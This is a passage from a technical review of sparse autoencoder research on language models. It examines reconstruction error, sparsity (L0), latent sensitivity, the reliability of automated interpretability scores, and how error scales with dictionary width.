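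The absorption result is surprising because Costa and colleagues designed the method partly to handle general and specific features. In principle, once the step for "starts with S" has removed the general part of "short", only the specific part should remain. But this fails if the dictionary contains the merged direction $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$ from the earlier example. The activation $g + s$ has an inner product of 1.41 with that direction and only 1 with $g$, so a greedy search picks the merged latent first and leaves no residual. For other words starting with S, the search correctly picks $g$. Matching Pursuit therefore produces the absorbed code automatically, while an ordinary encoder has to learn to switch the general latent off.

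### Better encoders do sometimes help

A stronger encoder can still help. O'Neill and colleagues found that more expressive encoders gave more interpretable latents on GPT-2. The improved SAE that Claude found on SynthSAEBench also adds a refinement step. It computes a code, passes the reconstruction error back through the encoder, adds 0.3 times the result and selects the latents again. One refinement step raised the recovery scores. With more than three, the SAE explained more variance but no longer followed the true features well.

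A reader of Chanin's post reported an even higher F1 of 0.989 with a different refinement, which checks each active latent after encoding and switches it off if removing it would barely worsen the reconstruction. Reconstruction error is useful here because it is used to remove latents, so it can't reward an SAE for activating spurious ones.

The dictionary seems to be a bigger obstacle than the encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder of trained SAEs with an algorithm that solves for the code on each input. With the true dictionary, this algorithm recovered the features almost perfectly, even in combinations that were missing from the training data. With the SAE's own dictionary, it didn't close the gap, because many of the learned directions were badly wrong. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews similar experiments, including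 one on a real model in which extra refinement on a fixed dictionary improved reconstruction but hardly changed BatchTopK's probing scores.

Learning the dictionary *with* per-input solving looks more promising. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that this beat TopK SAEs at sparse probing on all eight datasets they tried with Gemma-2-2B. The contrast with Matching Pursuit suggests that how an encoder searches, and how that search shapes the dictionary during training, matters more than how closely the encoder can fit an activation.

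### Variance that the model does not use

There is also reason to doubt reconstruction error because it includes variance that may not affect later layers, which would be a problem even for an SAE with an ideal encoder.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions instead. They put the reconstruction into the frozen model, run the remaining layers and penalise the change in the output. The fuller version of their loss is

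$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda\sum_i |z_i| + \frac{\beta}{L - l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|_2^2$$

Here $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the model's predictions without and with the SAE, and KL measures the difference between them. The SAE is at layer $l$ of $L$, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the activations at a later layer $k$ without and with it. The last term, with strength $\beta$, keeps the later activations close to their normal values, and the simpler version omits it. No term requires an accurate reconstruction at layer $l$ itself.

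On GPT-2 small, the researchers compared SAEs that raised the model's prediction loss by similar amounts:

| Layer | Training | L0 | Live latents | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reconstruction | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | Output only | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | Output and later layers | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
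| 6 | Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Reconstruction | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | Output only | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | Output and later layers | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

The end-to-end SAEs needed at most about half as many active latents, and fewer latents in total, but they were much worse at reconstructing their input activations. At layer 6, the output-only SAE's reconstructions were on average less than a third as long as the originals, excluding the first token. This shrinkage does less damage than it seems to, because the model rescales the residual stream before each later layer uses it.

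Braun and colleagues found one direction that accounts for some of the difference. At layer 10, the standard SAE had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from the direction in which activations varied most. The SAE trained on output and later layers had only two latents in that region. The researchers then replaced each activation's component along this direction, except at the first token, with the component from another text. This barely changed GPT-2's predictions, and doing the same for any of the other 29 directions with the most variance changed them more. The standard SAE was therefore using capacity to represent something that had little effect on the model's predictions.

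If a "feature" is something the model computes with, an L0 chosen by reconstruction error may be too high, because some of the active latents describe variance that doesn't affect the output. This complicates the claim that most SAEs have too low an L0, since the correct L0 depends on whether a dictionary should describe the whole activation or only the part that affects the output. A direction that doesn't affect the next prediction may still be real, though, and someone studying everything a model represents might want to keep it.

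Preserving predictions doesn't guarantee true features either. Two output-only SAEs trained with different random seeds learned quite different latents, and both produced later-layer activations that were far from normal. They seem to have learned different ways of getting the right output through the wrong computation. Adding the loss term for later-layer activations made the latents consistent between seeds but raised L0 somewhat. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as for a standard SAE.

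### A matching latent that never fires

A latent may play no part in representing a true feature even if its direction matches that feature almost perfectly. Bal's 2026 audit tested this on the 22 well-represented features of the small model described earlier. For each feature, Bal found the most similar dictionary direction, presented the feature on its own and set the matching latent to zero. If the latent represents the feature, the model's output for that feature should fall and the other outputs should hardly change. Bal also tested the reverse by forcing the latent on when the feature was absent.

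In the SAE with $k = 4$, the two latents mentioned earlier that never fired for their features still matched those features' directions almost exactly (a similarity above 0.999, ignoring sign). The cause was the opposite-pair arrangement from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Features 1 and 8, for instance, had nearly opposite directions, and the dictionary had one latent for both. A similarity score that ignores sign counts both features as recovered, but the latent can only take positive values, so it fired for feature 1 and never for feature 8. The latent could still be used to steer feature 8, because forcing it to a negative value produced that feature, with an effect 310 times as large as the average effect on other features.

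According to the audit's abstract, up to 77% of recovered features were inert in a deliberately poor SAE with $k = 13$. But that percentage is 17 of all 22 matched pairs, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as similar enough to count as recovered. In a later run with stricter control of randomness, 3 of 18 recovered features were inert at $k = 13$, compared with 2 of 22 at $k = 4$. That run also recovered a far larger share of features at $k = 13$ than the 11% in Bal's earlier experiments, so recovery at that setting depends heavily on the details of training.

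Bal also tried the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts defined by example sentences. Only seven had a reasonably similar latent, and one of those latents never fired. The sample is too small to estimate a rate for real models. SynthSAEBench partly guards against such misleading matches, because MCC allows each latent to match only one feature and F1 depends on when the latent fires.

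### Synthetic data with the answer built in

One objection to SynthSAEBench is that it assumes what it should test. Its features are linear by construction, and its trees, correlations and frequencies are guesses about language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and say that real networks may also contain structure nobody has thought to include.

The objection does little to weaken the general point. Anyone who treats lower error at equal L0 as evidence of truer features assumes that the two go together, and a single realistic case of lower error without truer features shows that the assumption is unsafe.

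The objection is much stronger against the ranking of designs. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to protect general features from specific ones, so data with many feature hierarchies favor them. On the synthetic data in *Sanity Checks*, described earlier, they recovered almost none of the true features, while TopK did well on one version of the data. SynthSAEBench may be biased against Matching Pursuit because it leaves out nonlinear features, which Costa and colleagues argue are part of that method's advantage. The Gemma results suggest that Matching Pursuit has real problems anyway, but those results come from one layer of one model.

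### What would settle it on real models

Researchers would need a measure of feature quality for real models that doesn't depend on reconstruction. Chanin tested several candidates by comparing how they and MCC ranked 35 SynthSAEBench dictionaries. Sparse probing with 16 latents agreed well with MCC on tasks that mixed features inside and outside the dictionary's expected range (rank correlation 0.82). TPP, with its usual setting of 10 latents, had a correlation of −0.03. SCR gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. These failures weaken the SAEBench finding that TPP favours an L0 above 400.

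Sparse probing gives noisy results when the dictionaries being compared are similar. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and on several common measures, including one version of sparse probing, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds. Squared error separated dictionaries more cleanly than any other measure, which helps explain why researchers keep using it.

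A convincing test would compare many designs trained on the same model at equal width and L0, with several runs of each, to see whether lower error predicts better probing on a large set of concepts. It should also check, as Bal did, that the matching latents fire when their concepts are present and that removing them changes little else. If the designs with lower error consistently did better, the SynthSAEBench result would probably be an artefact of its data. If they consistently did worse, as Matching Pursuit did on Gemma, the sparsity-reconstruction curve would be a poor way to choose between designs for anyone who wants the model's own features.

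## Does a sparser code make latents easier to understand?

A lower L0 means fewer latents to read for each token. Advocates of sparsity usually also claim that each of those latents will be easier to understand. Readability scores do tend to be higher at low L0, but they leave out much of what a reader would want to know about a latent.

### Readability scores at different L0 values

SAEBench's automated interpretability scores were often higher at low L0. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend for one design, TopK. They trained SAEs on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, sampled 100 latents from each, and had GPT-4o rate each latent's interpretability from 1 to 5. The average rating for TopK fell from above 4.0 at an L0 of 48 to about 3.7 at 72. ReLU and Gated SAEs had lower ratings that hardly changed with L0. Ratings were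 also stable for two designs that draw on several layers of the model, at about 3.9 for crosscoders and above 4.4 for the researchers' own RouteSAE.

With 100 latents per SAE, a drop of 0.3 points is only modest evidence. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.14, so the drop is roughly two standard errors. Shi and colleagues call the scores indicative rather than definitive. GPT-4o also rated each latent from texts that activated it and did not have to predict anything about new texts.

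The sample also left out many latents, because a latent qualified only if its value exceeded 15 in at least four contexts. For RouteSAE, raising this threshold increased the ratings. Fewer TopK latents qualified as L0 rose, so the ratings at different L0 values are for differently selected groups of latents.

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, avoid using a language model as a judge. They wrote 5,000 pairs of stories with GPT-4.1, each pair describing one subject in two contrasting ways. For each pair, they average every latent's value over each story. The contrastive score, $C$, is the largest difference between the two stories for any latent. The independence score, $I$, is the largest departure of any latent from its average over all the pairs. They rescale both and combine them as

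$$C + I - 0.25\,S$$

where $S$ is larger when more latents are active. On 36 SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, all with about 65,000 latents, this combined score fell as the number of active latents rose.

The last term makes that result partly circular. Gulko and colleagues added it after early experiments showed the same negative correlation, and they chose 0.25 because it gave the best agreement with SAEBench's interpretability scores. The two benchmarks ranked 70.1% of pairs of SAEs in the same order without the term and 77.3% with it. But SAEBench's scores tend to fall as L0 rises, so a penalty on active latents should improve the agreement regardless of what the stories measure. $C$ and $I$ also depend on the single most responsive latent, which may be quite unlike a typical one.

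Gao and colleagues' results on GPT-2 small, described earlier, also suggest that latents in sparser codes are easier to describe, since simple token patterns described latents less well as $k$ rose. The evidence is therefore fairly consistent, at least for TopK. But most of these methods measure how well a description fits the texts on which a latent fires.

### Latents that miss their own concept

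A description can fit every text that activates a latent even if the latent often stays off on other texts that fit the description. Suppose 1,000 passages in a dataset contain a harmful request, and a latent fires on 600 of them and on nothing else. The description "harmful requests" fits all 600, but someone using the latent as a detector would miss the other 400.

Automated interpretability scores rarely reflect this, because the test takes its positive examples from texts that activate the latent. A missed passage could appear only among the random texts. With ten random texts per latent, as in SAEBench, the chance of including any of the 400 missed passages is about 0.4%.

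*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it. To estimate this, Tian, Tian and Hu show GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a latent, have it write ten similar ones, and count how many of the new texts activate the latent. GPT-4.1-mini never sees a written description of the latent, so a vague description can't lower the measured sensitivity.

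In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents and an L0 of 107, 82 of the 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. To check that the generated texts were fair tests, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with texts that did activate it. They rated 79% of these indistinguishable from the activating texts, compared with 83% when the text being compared was a real activating example.

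About 6% of the well-described latents missed at least half of the texts they should have fired on. The true share could be higher or lower, because only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled latents were common enough, and fired on short enough texts, to be tested. Absorption by a more specific latent is one likely cause of the misses.

Other results also suggest that interpretability scores don't reflect missed firings. Adding the training term from *C2R* (2026), which is meant to reduce splitting and absorption, did not significantly change the scores. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines latents that fire on a noun but stop when the text adds an adjective. These latents scored about as well as those that kept firing, with a weak tendency towards lower scores.

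Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity tended to be slightly lower in sparser codes, the opposite of what we would expect if sparser codes had more dependable latents. Among 29 Gemma Scope SAEs with L0 values from 20 to 200, those with higher L0 had higher average sensitivity at the same width. The effect was small, with averages between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents. A noisier comparison of seven designs from SAEBench showed the same general trend.

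### Paraphrases and the TopK cutoff

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found that more active latents *reduced* sensitivity for rarely active latents in TopK SAEs. They test each latent with paraphrases. If $x'$ is a paraphrase of the text $x$, the sensitivity of latent $i$ is

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,z_i(x)>0}\;P\big(z_i(x')>0\big)$$

where the average covers only texts on which the latent fires. They trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with three widths and three values of $k$, and ran each combination three times. Rare latents were those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. These are the averages over the three widths:

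| $k$ | Sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

In the widest dictionary, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 over the same range of $k$. Common latents were much more stable, with a sensitivity of 0.956 even in that dictionary at $k = 128$.

In a near-tie, the $k$th and $(k+1)$th largest encoder outputs differ by less than 0.01. A paraphrase shifts these outputs slightly, which can push a latent just above the cutoff out of the code. In one example, a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content moved a latent from 128th, the last place in the code, to 155th. Active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it.

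Huang and colleagues' repair adds a term to the training loss. For every latent that is active on the original text, it compares the latent's raw output on the paraphrase, $u_i(x')$, with a soft average $B(x')$ of the outputs ranked just below the cutoff:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = w\,\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\max\big(0,\;\delta - (u_i(x') - B(x'))\big)\Big]$$

The weight $w$ sets the strength of the term, which is zero when every such latent exceeds its competitors by at least $\delta$. With 12,288 latents and $k = 128$, the repair raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 on texts not used to develop the method. Reconstruction error hardly changed, going from 0.880 to 0.888. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, sensitivity rose only from 0.929 to 0.946, and on Gemma-2-9B it fell slightly, from 0.647 to 0.639.

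The repaired latents may not follow meaning much more closely than before. The share of active latents that stayed on for the true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but latents also stayed on more often for a paraphrase of a different text. The gap between the two rates rose only from 0.238 to 0.248, so much of the gain could come from latents staying on more often in general.

Crowding at the cutoff may not fully explain the lost latents either. The repair left the share of near-ties at about 54%. Another method halved that share but lowered the sensitivity of rare latents and quadrupled the reconstruction error.

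The two studies of sensitivity conflict less than they seem to. Tian and colleagues start mostly from texts that activate a latent strongly, while Huang and colleagues count every activation, however weak. Raising $k$ adds weak activations that a paraphrase can easily remove, but it doesn't necessarily make the strong ones less reliable. Huang and colleagues also tested the SAE on activations averaged over all the tokens in a text, although it was trained on single tokens, so their figures may not apply to ordinary use. And some latents represent a particular wording, so they should stop activating when the wording changes.

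### Random directions and untrained models

A latent can be easy to describe even if it teaches us little about the language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this with SAEs in which some parts stay random, or nearly so, throughout training. In the "soft-frozen" version, each dictionary direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents from each SAE and then predicted activations on 100 texts per latent, half of which activated it. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160, the average accuracy was 0.88 with soft-frozen directions and 0.90 with full training.

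This control is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in a learned direction, and the encoder trains freely. The interpretability score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, so restricting the dictionary should make little difference to it. When the researchers froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The score can therefore distinguish a trained encoder from a random one, but it is weak evidence that the dictionary's directions are right.

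Sparse probing with one latent distinguished the SAEs even less. At an L0 of 225, accuracy was 0.70 with trained directions, 0.70 with completely random ones and 0.65 with a random encoder. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a labelled concept by chance. RAVEL, the test of editing one fact without changing others, distinguished the SAEs better. Soft-frozen SAEs matched trained ones, but completely random directions lowered the score from about 0.73 to about 0.60.

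In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model rather than the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs, mostly with $k = 32$, on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. For 100 latents per SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions and then judged whether marked tokens activated the latent. In the larger models, SAEs for the trained and random versions had similar scores. A control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared scored near chance.

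The scores may still measure readability accurately. Even a model with random weights preserves information about its input words, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires only on "Tuesday", which is very easy to describe. In the random models, latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens, while in the trained models they became less token-specific in later layers.

This matters for sparsity because a sparser SAE could score higher on average just by learning more single-word latents. Neither study tests this over a useful range of sparsity levels. *Sanity Checks* gives interpretability scores only at an L0 of 160, and Heap and colleagues compared only $k = 16$ and $k = 32$, on one model.

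### How repeatable the scores are

Chanin measured the noise in SAEBench by running it five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. The automated interpretability score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. The scores of two SAEs therefore have to differ by about 0.016 before a single run of each can reliably separate them, so the score is precise enough to detect a moderate effect of L0.

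Small differences between SAEs are harder to measure, because results also vary between training runs. In Chanin's comparison of similar Matryoshka SAEs, described earlier, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and the interpretability score was not one of them. SCR and TPP zero groups of latents and measure the effect on classifiers. With 500 latents zeroed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, so by these measures an untrained SAE would be better.

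Scores for individual latents are much less repeatable than averages across latents. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents repeatedly while changing the example texts, the corpus, the model that wrote the descriptions, or their wording. They report the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents, so 1 would mean perfect repeatability. For detection, the most stable of their four scores, this share was 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B when they used new examples from the same corpus. The ten highest-scoring latents in one draw of examples overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as often as expected by chance.

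Averages over about 250 latents varied less. Across four corpora, the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. The simulation score, which measures how well a model predicts how strongly a latent fires on each token, ranged more widely, from 0.567 to 0.705.

van der Ben and colleagues found that these scoring choices together explained more of the variation than SAE design did. That is a good reason not to compare the score of a sparse dictionary in one paper with that of a denser dictionary in another. It doesn't rule out a real difference between averages within one study, because even a small consistent difference can be measurable over enough latents. Their main SAEs all had $k = 160$, so they did not measure how L0 affects the scores.

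### Descriptions that fit many latents

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 latents that people had labelled by hand in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. They had only 235 different descriptions, and 82.1% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. The most common description, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents. Interpretability scoring tests each description only against its own latent's activations, so all 101 could score well.

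The 82.1% figure overstates the problem for any one dictionary. The 101 latents come from 18 combinations of layer and component across two models, and if several layers represent plural nouns, each of their dictionaries should have a latent for them. The labelled latents are also heavily weighted towards grammar. But duplicates also occur within a single layer and component. In one case, ten latents share the label "she".

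McCann proposes a discrimination score to detect such duplicates, which compares a latent with others that fire on similar texts. For each neighbour, the researcher finds one text that activates only the original latent and one that activates only the neighbour. A judge sees the original latent's description and estimates how likely each text is to activate that latent. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to the text that does. Two latents for plural nouns, if described only as "plural nouns", would score about 0.5, the same as guessing.

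McCann did not run this test on any SAEs. Sparser codes could do better on it if they make latents fire in more distinct situations, or worse if they split one concept across several latents with the same short description.

### The latents that contribute most

Most interpretability scores are averages over randomly chosen latents, so a latent that barely contributes to any code counts as much as one that contributes a great deal. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, correct for this by measuring each latent's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input:

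$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|z_i(x)|}{\sum_j |z_j(x)|}$$

They also use a stricter test of descriptions. A judge sees three texts with low, medium and high activation and has to put them in order, rather than predict whether a latent fires. A random guess would be right one time in six.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge ordered all three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. This average gap is small, but for BatchTopK SAEs the judge was correct 61.5% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least dominant. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had no significant gap. Zhang and Wang suggest this may be because their L0 is high.

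Dominant latents were also more redundant. In the median SAE, latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicate directions (cosine of at least 0.7) as the average active latent. Some of these pairs fire in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times, although their dictionary directions had a cosine of 0.74. Adding either direction to the activations raised the model's score for the token "aim" by a similar amount. Someone who knew exactly when each latent fires could therefore still miss that both affect the model in much the same way.

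Zhang and Wang found that a lower L0 usually went with higher dominance, including in 17 of 18 combinations of width and design on GPT-2 small. Some of this is arithmetic, since each of 20 equally strong latents makes up 5% of a code, while each of 100 makes up 1%. Even so, a wrong description of a latent misrepresents more of the code when that latent makes up a larger share of it. Zhang and Wang ask whether stronger sparsity separates concepts or mainly concentrates the code in a few dominant latents, but they can't tell from their correlations.

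### Do readable dictionaries steer better?

Steering tests whether readable latents are also useful for changing a model's behaviour. The earlier results from Wang and colleagues compared SAEs within each L0. Readability predicted steering fairly well at an L0 of 50 but not at 520 or 820. Over all 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between readability and steering was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419), so the more readable SAE also steered better in about 65% of the 4,005 possible pairs.

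For each SAE, the researchers scored 1,000 latents for interpretability and used 100 of them for steering. They added each latent's direction to the model's activations at six strengths, chose the best strength on five instructions and tested it on five others. The final score is the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept, the instruction and fluency, so it falls sharply if any one rating is low. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 give a score of 1, although their ordinary average is 1.5.

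The correlation was positive within each of the three language models, at 0.22, 0.46 and 0.31, so differences between models can't explain all of it. But each model's SAEs vary in L0, and sparsity might improve readability and steering for separate reasons. Another reason to expect only a modest link is that steering uses a latent's direction in the dictionary, which interpretability scores don't test.

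Wang and colleagues then amplified each latent, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, and selected the latents with the largest changes. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. The correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero, but steering was now measured by how much each SAE gained from selection. An SAE that already steered well may have had less room to improve, so the result doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant to how well the selected latents steer.

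### What would settle the question

When researchers use one scoring method throughout, descriptions tend to predict a latent's activations somewhat better at low L0. None of the controls contradicts this, but none tests it over a wide range of L0 values. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that latents in sparser codes detect their concepts more reliably, since sensitivity rose with L0 in one study and fell for rare latents in another.

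A better experiment would be to train SAEs of one design and width at L0 values from about 20 to 400, with several runs at each, and score them with the same texts and judge. The sweep should then be repeated on a version of the language model with random weights. If the scores rose equally in both models as L0 fell, the sparser latents would probably just be simpler. A larger rise in the trained model would suggest that sparsity helps to isolate concepts the model has learned. The same SAEs should also be evaluated with McCann's discrimination test and a sensitivity test that separates strong from weak activations.

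Researchers should also test people on whole codes, because understanding an activation requires reading all of its active latents together. Participants could see the description and value of every active latent on a token and try to predict, in a fixed time, how removing one of them would change the model's output. Someone with 20 descriptions would have more time for each than someone with 200, but might do worse if the shorter list left out information that mattered.

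## Can a larger dictionary replace more active latents?

Training a wider dictionary might recover the accuracy lost by using fewer active latents. In the earlier example with three directions, adding a fourth let one active latent replace two. On GPT-4's activations, the same replacement takes many more added latents, and some error seems to remain at any width people can train.

### What an active latent is worth

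Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 activations and fitted one formula to their errors. For $m$ latents, of which $k$ are active, it is

$$L(m,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln m \,-\, 0.042\ln k\,\ln m} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}$$

The error $L$ is the unexplained share of the activations' variance. The exponential on the left is the reducible error, which approaches zero as the dictionary widens. At a fixed $k$, it is proportional to $m^{-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)}$, so extra width helps more when more latents are active. Doubling the width cuts the reducible error by 11% at $k = 32$ and by 14% at $k = 128$. The constant −0.50 sets the overall size of this error. In any dictionary with more than about 500 latents, the reducible error falls as $k$ grows, because the product term outweighs the opposing term $0.26\ln k$.

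The exponential on the right is the floor. It depends only on $k$, so widening the dictionary leaves it unchanged.

| Latents | $k$ | Reducible error | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{20}$ (1.0 million) | 32 | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
| $2^{24}$ (16.8 million) | 32 | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| $2^{20}$ | 128 | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.277 |
| $2^{24}$ | 128 | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.231 |

With a million latents and $k = 32$ active, making the dictionary 16 times wider lowers the predicted error to 0.299, while quadrupling $k$ instead lowers it to 0.277. Both changes cut the reducible error to about 0.100, so the higher $k$ does better only because its error floor is lower.

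By the formula, an SAE with only 32 active latents would need about 76 million latents to reach 0.277, more than 70 times as many as at the start. With a billion latents, an SAE with $k = 128$ would have a total error equal to the floor for $k = 32$, so no SAE with $k = 32$, however wide, could match a $k = 128$ SAE larger than that. Both figures are extrapolations, since the largest SAE in the study had 16 million latents.

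Training a wider dictionary also takes much more compute. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as $m^{0.65}$, where $m$ is the dictionary width. If the compute per token is proportional to width, a dictionary 16 times wider takes about 100 times as much compute. At $k = 32$, Gao and colleagues needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error on larger language models, and each increase in width reduced the error less on those models.

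The formula holds only when $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions. It still gives an error floor of 12% at $k = 10{,}000$, although the error should be zero once $k$ reaches the number of dimensions.

### The error that width leaves behind

Gao and colleagues added the floor because it made their curves fit much better. They suggested that activations might contain components with little structure, or even pure noise, which a sparse code cannot compress. They tested this by training SAEs on 768-dimensional random noise, as Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Geometric Wall*. The error fell with width $m$ as $m^{-0.04}$, compared with about $m^{-0.26}$ on GPT-2 small. Doubling the width removed less than 3% of the error on noise and about 16% on real activations. The error from a noise-like component in the activations would fall so slowly that it would look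 like a floor.

The fitted value may not be a strict lower bound on the error, because the lookup table described earlier has no error even with one active latent. It describes the error that remains at the widths people have tried and, by extrapolation, at moderately larger ones.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined what the missing part consists of. Their main results come from the Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each SAE, they fitted a linear regression to predict the error vector, $x - \hat{x}$, from the activation $x$. The predicted part is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error.

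A missing feature should leave an error that can be predicted linearly from $x$. If a dictionary has no latent for a feature whose direction is perpendicular to the others, the error always contains that feature at full strength, and a linear function of $x$ can compute that strength. The regressions explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, and they explained less for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0.

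Engels and colleagues then extended the trends to wider dictionaries at an L0 near 60. They divided the error at layer 20 into three parts:

| Part of the error | Expected change as width grows |
|---|---|
| Absent features | Shrinks as the dictionary learns them |
| Remaining linear error | Levels off above zero |
| Nonlinear error | Stays roughly constant |

This division depends on the nonlinear error staying constant as width increases, which it did only in the two middle layers. In the other four layers tested, the error fell somewhat, though few SAEs were available for those layers.

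A better encoder did not remove the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries and the number of active latents fixed, but used a slower search to choose each code. Total error fell by 3 to 5%, while the nonlinear part barely changed. They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one SAE. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features than the linear part, but they are too small to show that it contains none.

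A limit on active latents can produce nonlinear error even when the features are linear. Suppose a dictionary has latents for three perpendicular features, but only the two strongest can be active. The weakest feature is left out of the reconstruction when the other two are present and included when either is absent, so the error is not a linear function of the activation. The nonlinear error also fell as L0 rose, as we would expect if the sparsity limit caused part of it.

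### Latents spread over a curve

The floor may also come from features that need more than one direction. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) considers features whose values form a curve or surface, called a manifold. For example, a language model might represent the days of the week as points around a circle.

Reconstructing points on a circle shows how a larger dictionary can substitute for more active latents. Three latents with directions 120 degrees apart in the circle's plane can reconstruct every point exactly if two can be active at once. If only one can be active, its direction must be close to the point's for an accurate reconstruction, so the SAE needs many latents spread around the circle.

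| Latents around the circle | Mean squared error with one active |
|---|---|
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% |

Each doubling of the width cuts the error by a factor of about four, but the extra latents represent smaller and smaller arcs of one concept. Michaud and colleagues worry that an SAE may use its latents this way on a common manifold instead of learning rare features.

They treat training as a problem of dividing $m$ latents among features. Suppose the $i$th most common feature occurs with a probability proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, and the error on each feature falls as $q^{-b}$ when it has $q$ latents. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the number of features that the SAE learns grows in proportion to its width. If $b$ is smaller, the number grows only as

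$$m^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation with $a = 0.5$ and a much smaller $b$, where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

By this reasoning, a circle is probably harmless, since its error with one active latent falls as $q^{-2}$. On a $D$-dimensional manifold, the distance between evenly spread latents shrinks roughly as $q^{-1/D}$, so the squared error falls as $q^{-2/D}$. The exponent $b$ falls to 0.1 at about 20 dimensions.

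Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs have this problem, because nobody knows how common real features are or what shapes they have. Their experiments give some reason for optimism. L1 SAEs trained on a circle made use of dozens of latents, but when the points also varied in their distance from the origin, as the strength of a real feature might, extra latents soon stopped helping.

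### Why layers differ

Gao and colleagues fitted their formula at one depth in GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model. Zaher and colleagues fitted a version of it at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 68 layers in all, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. They wanted to know whether the shape of a layer's activations predicts how quickly error falls with width.

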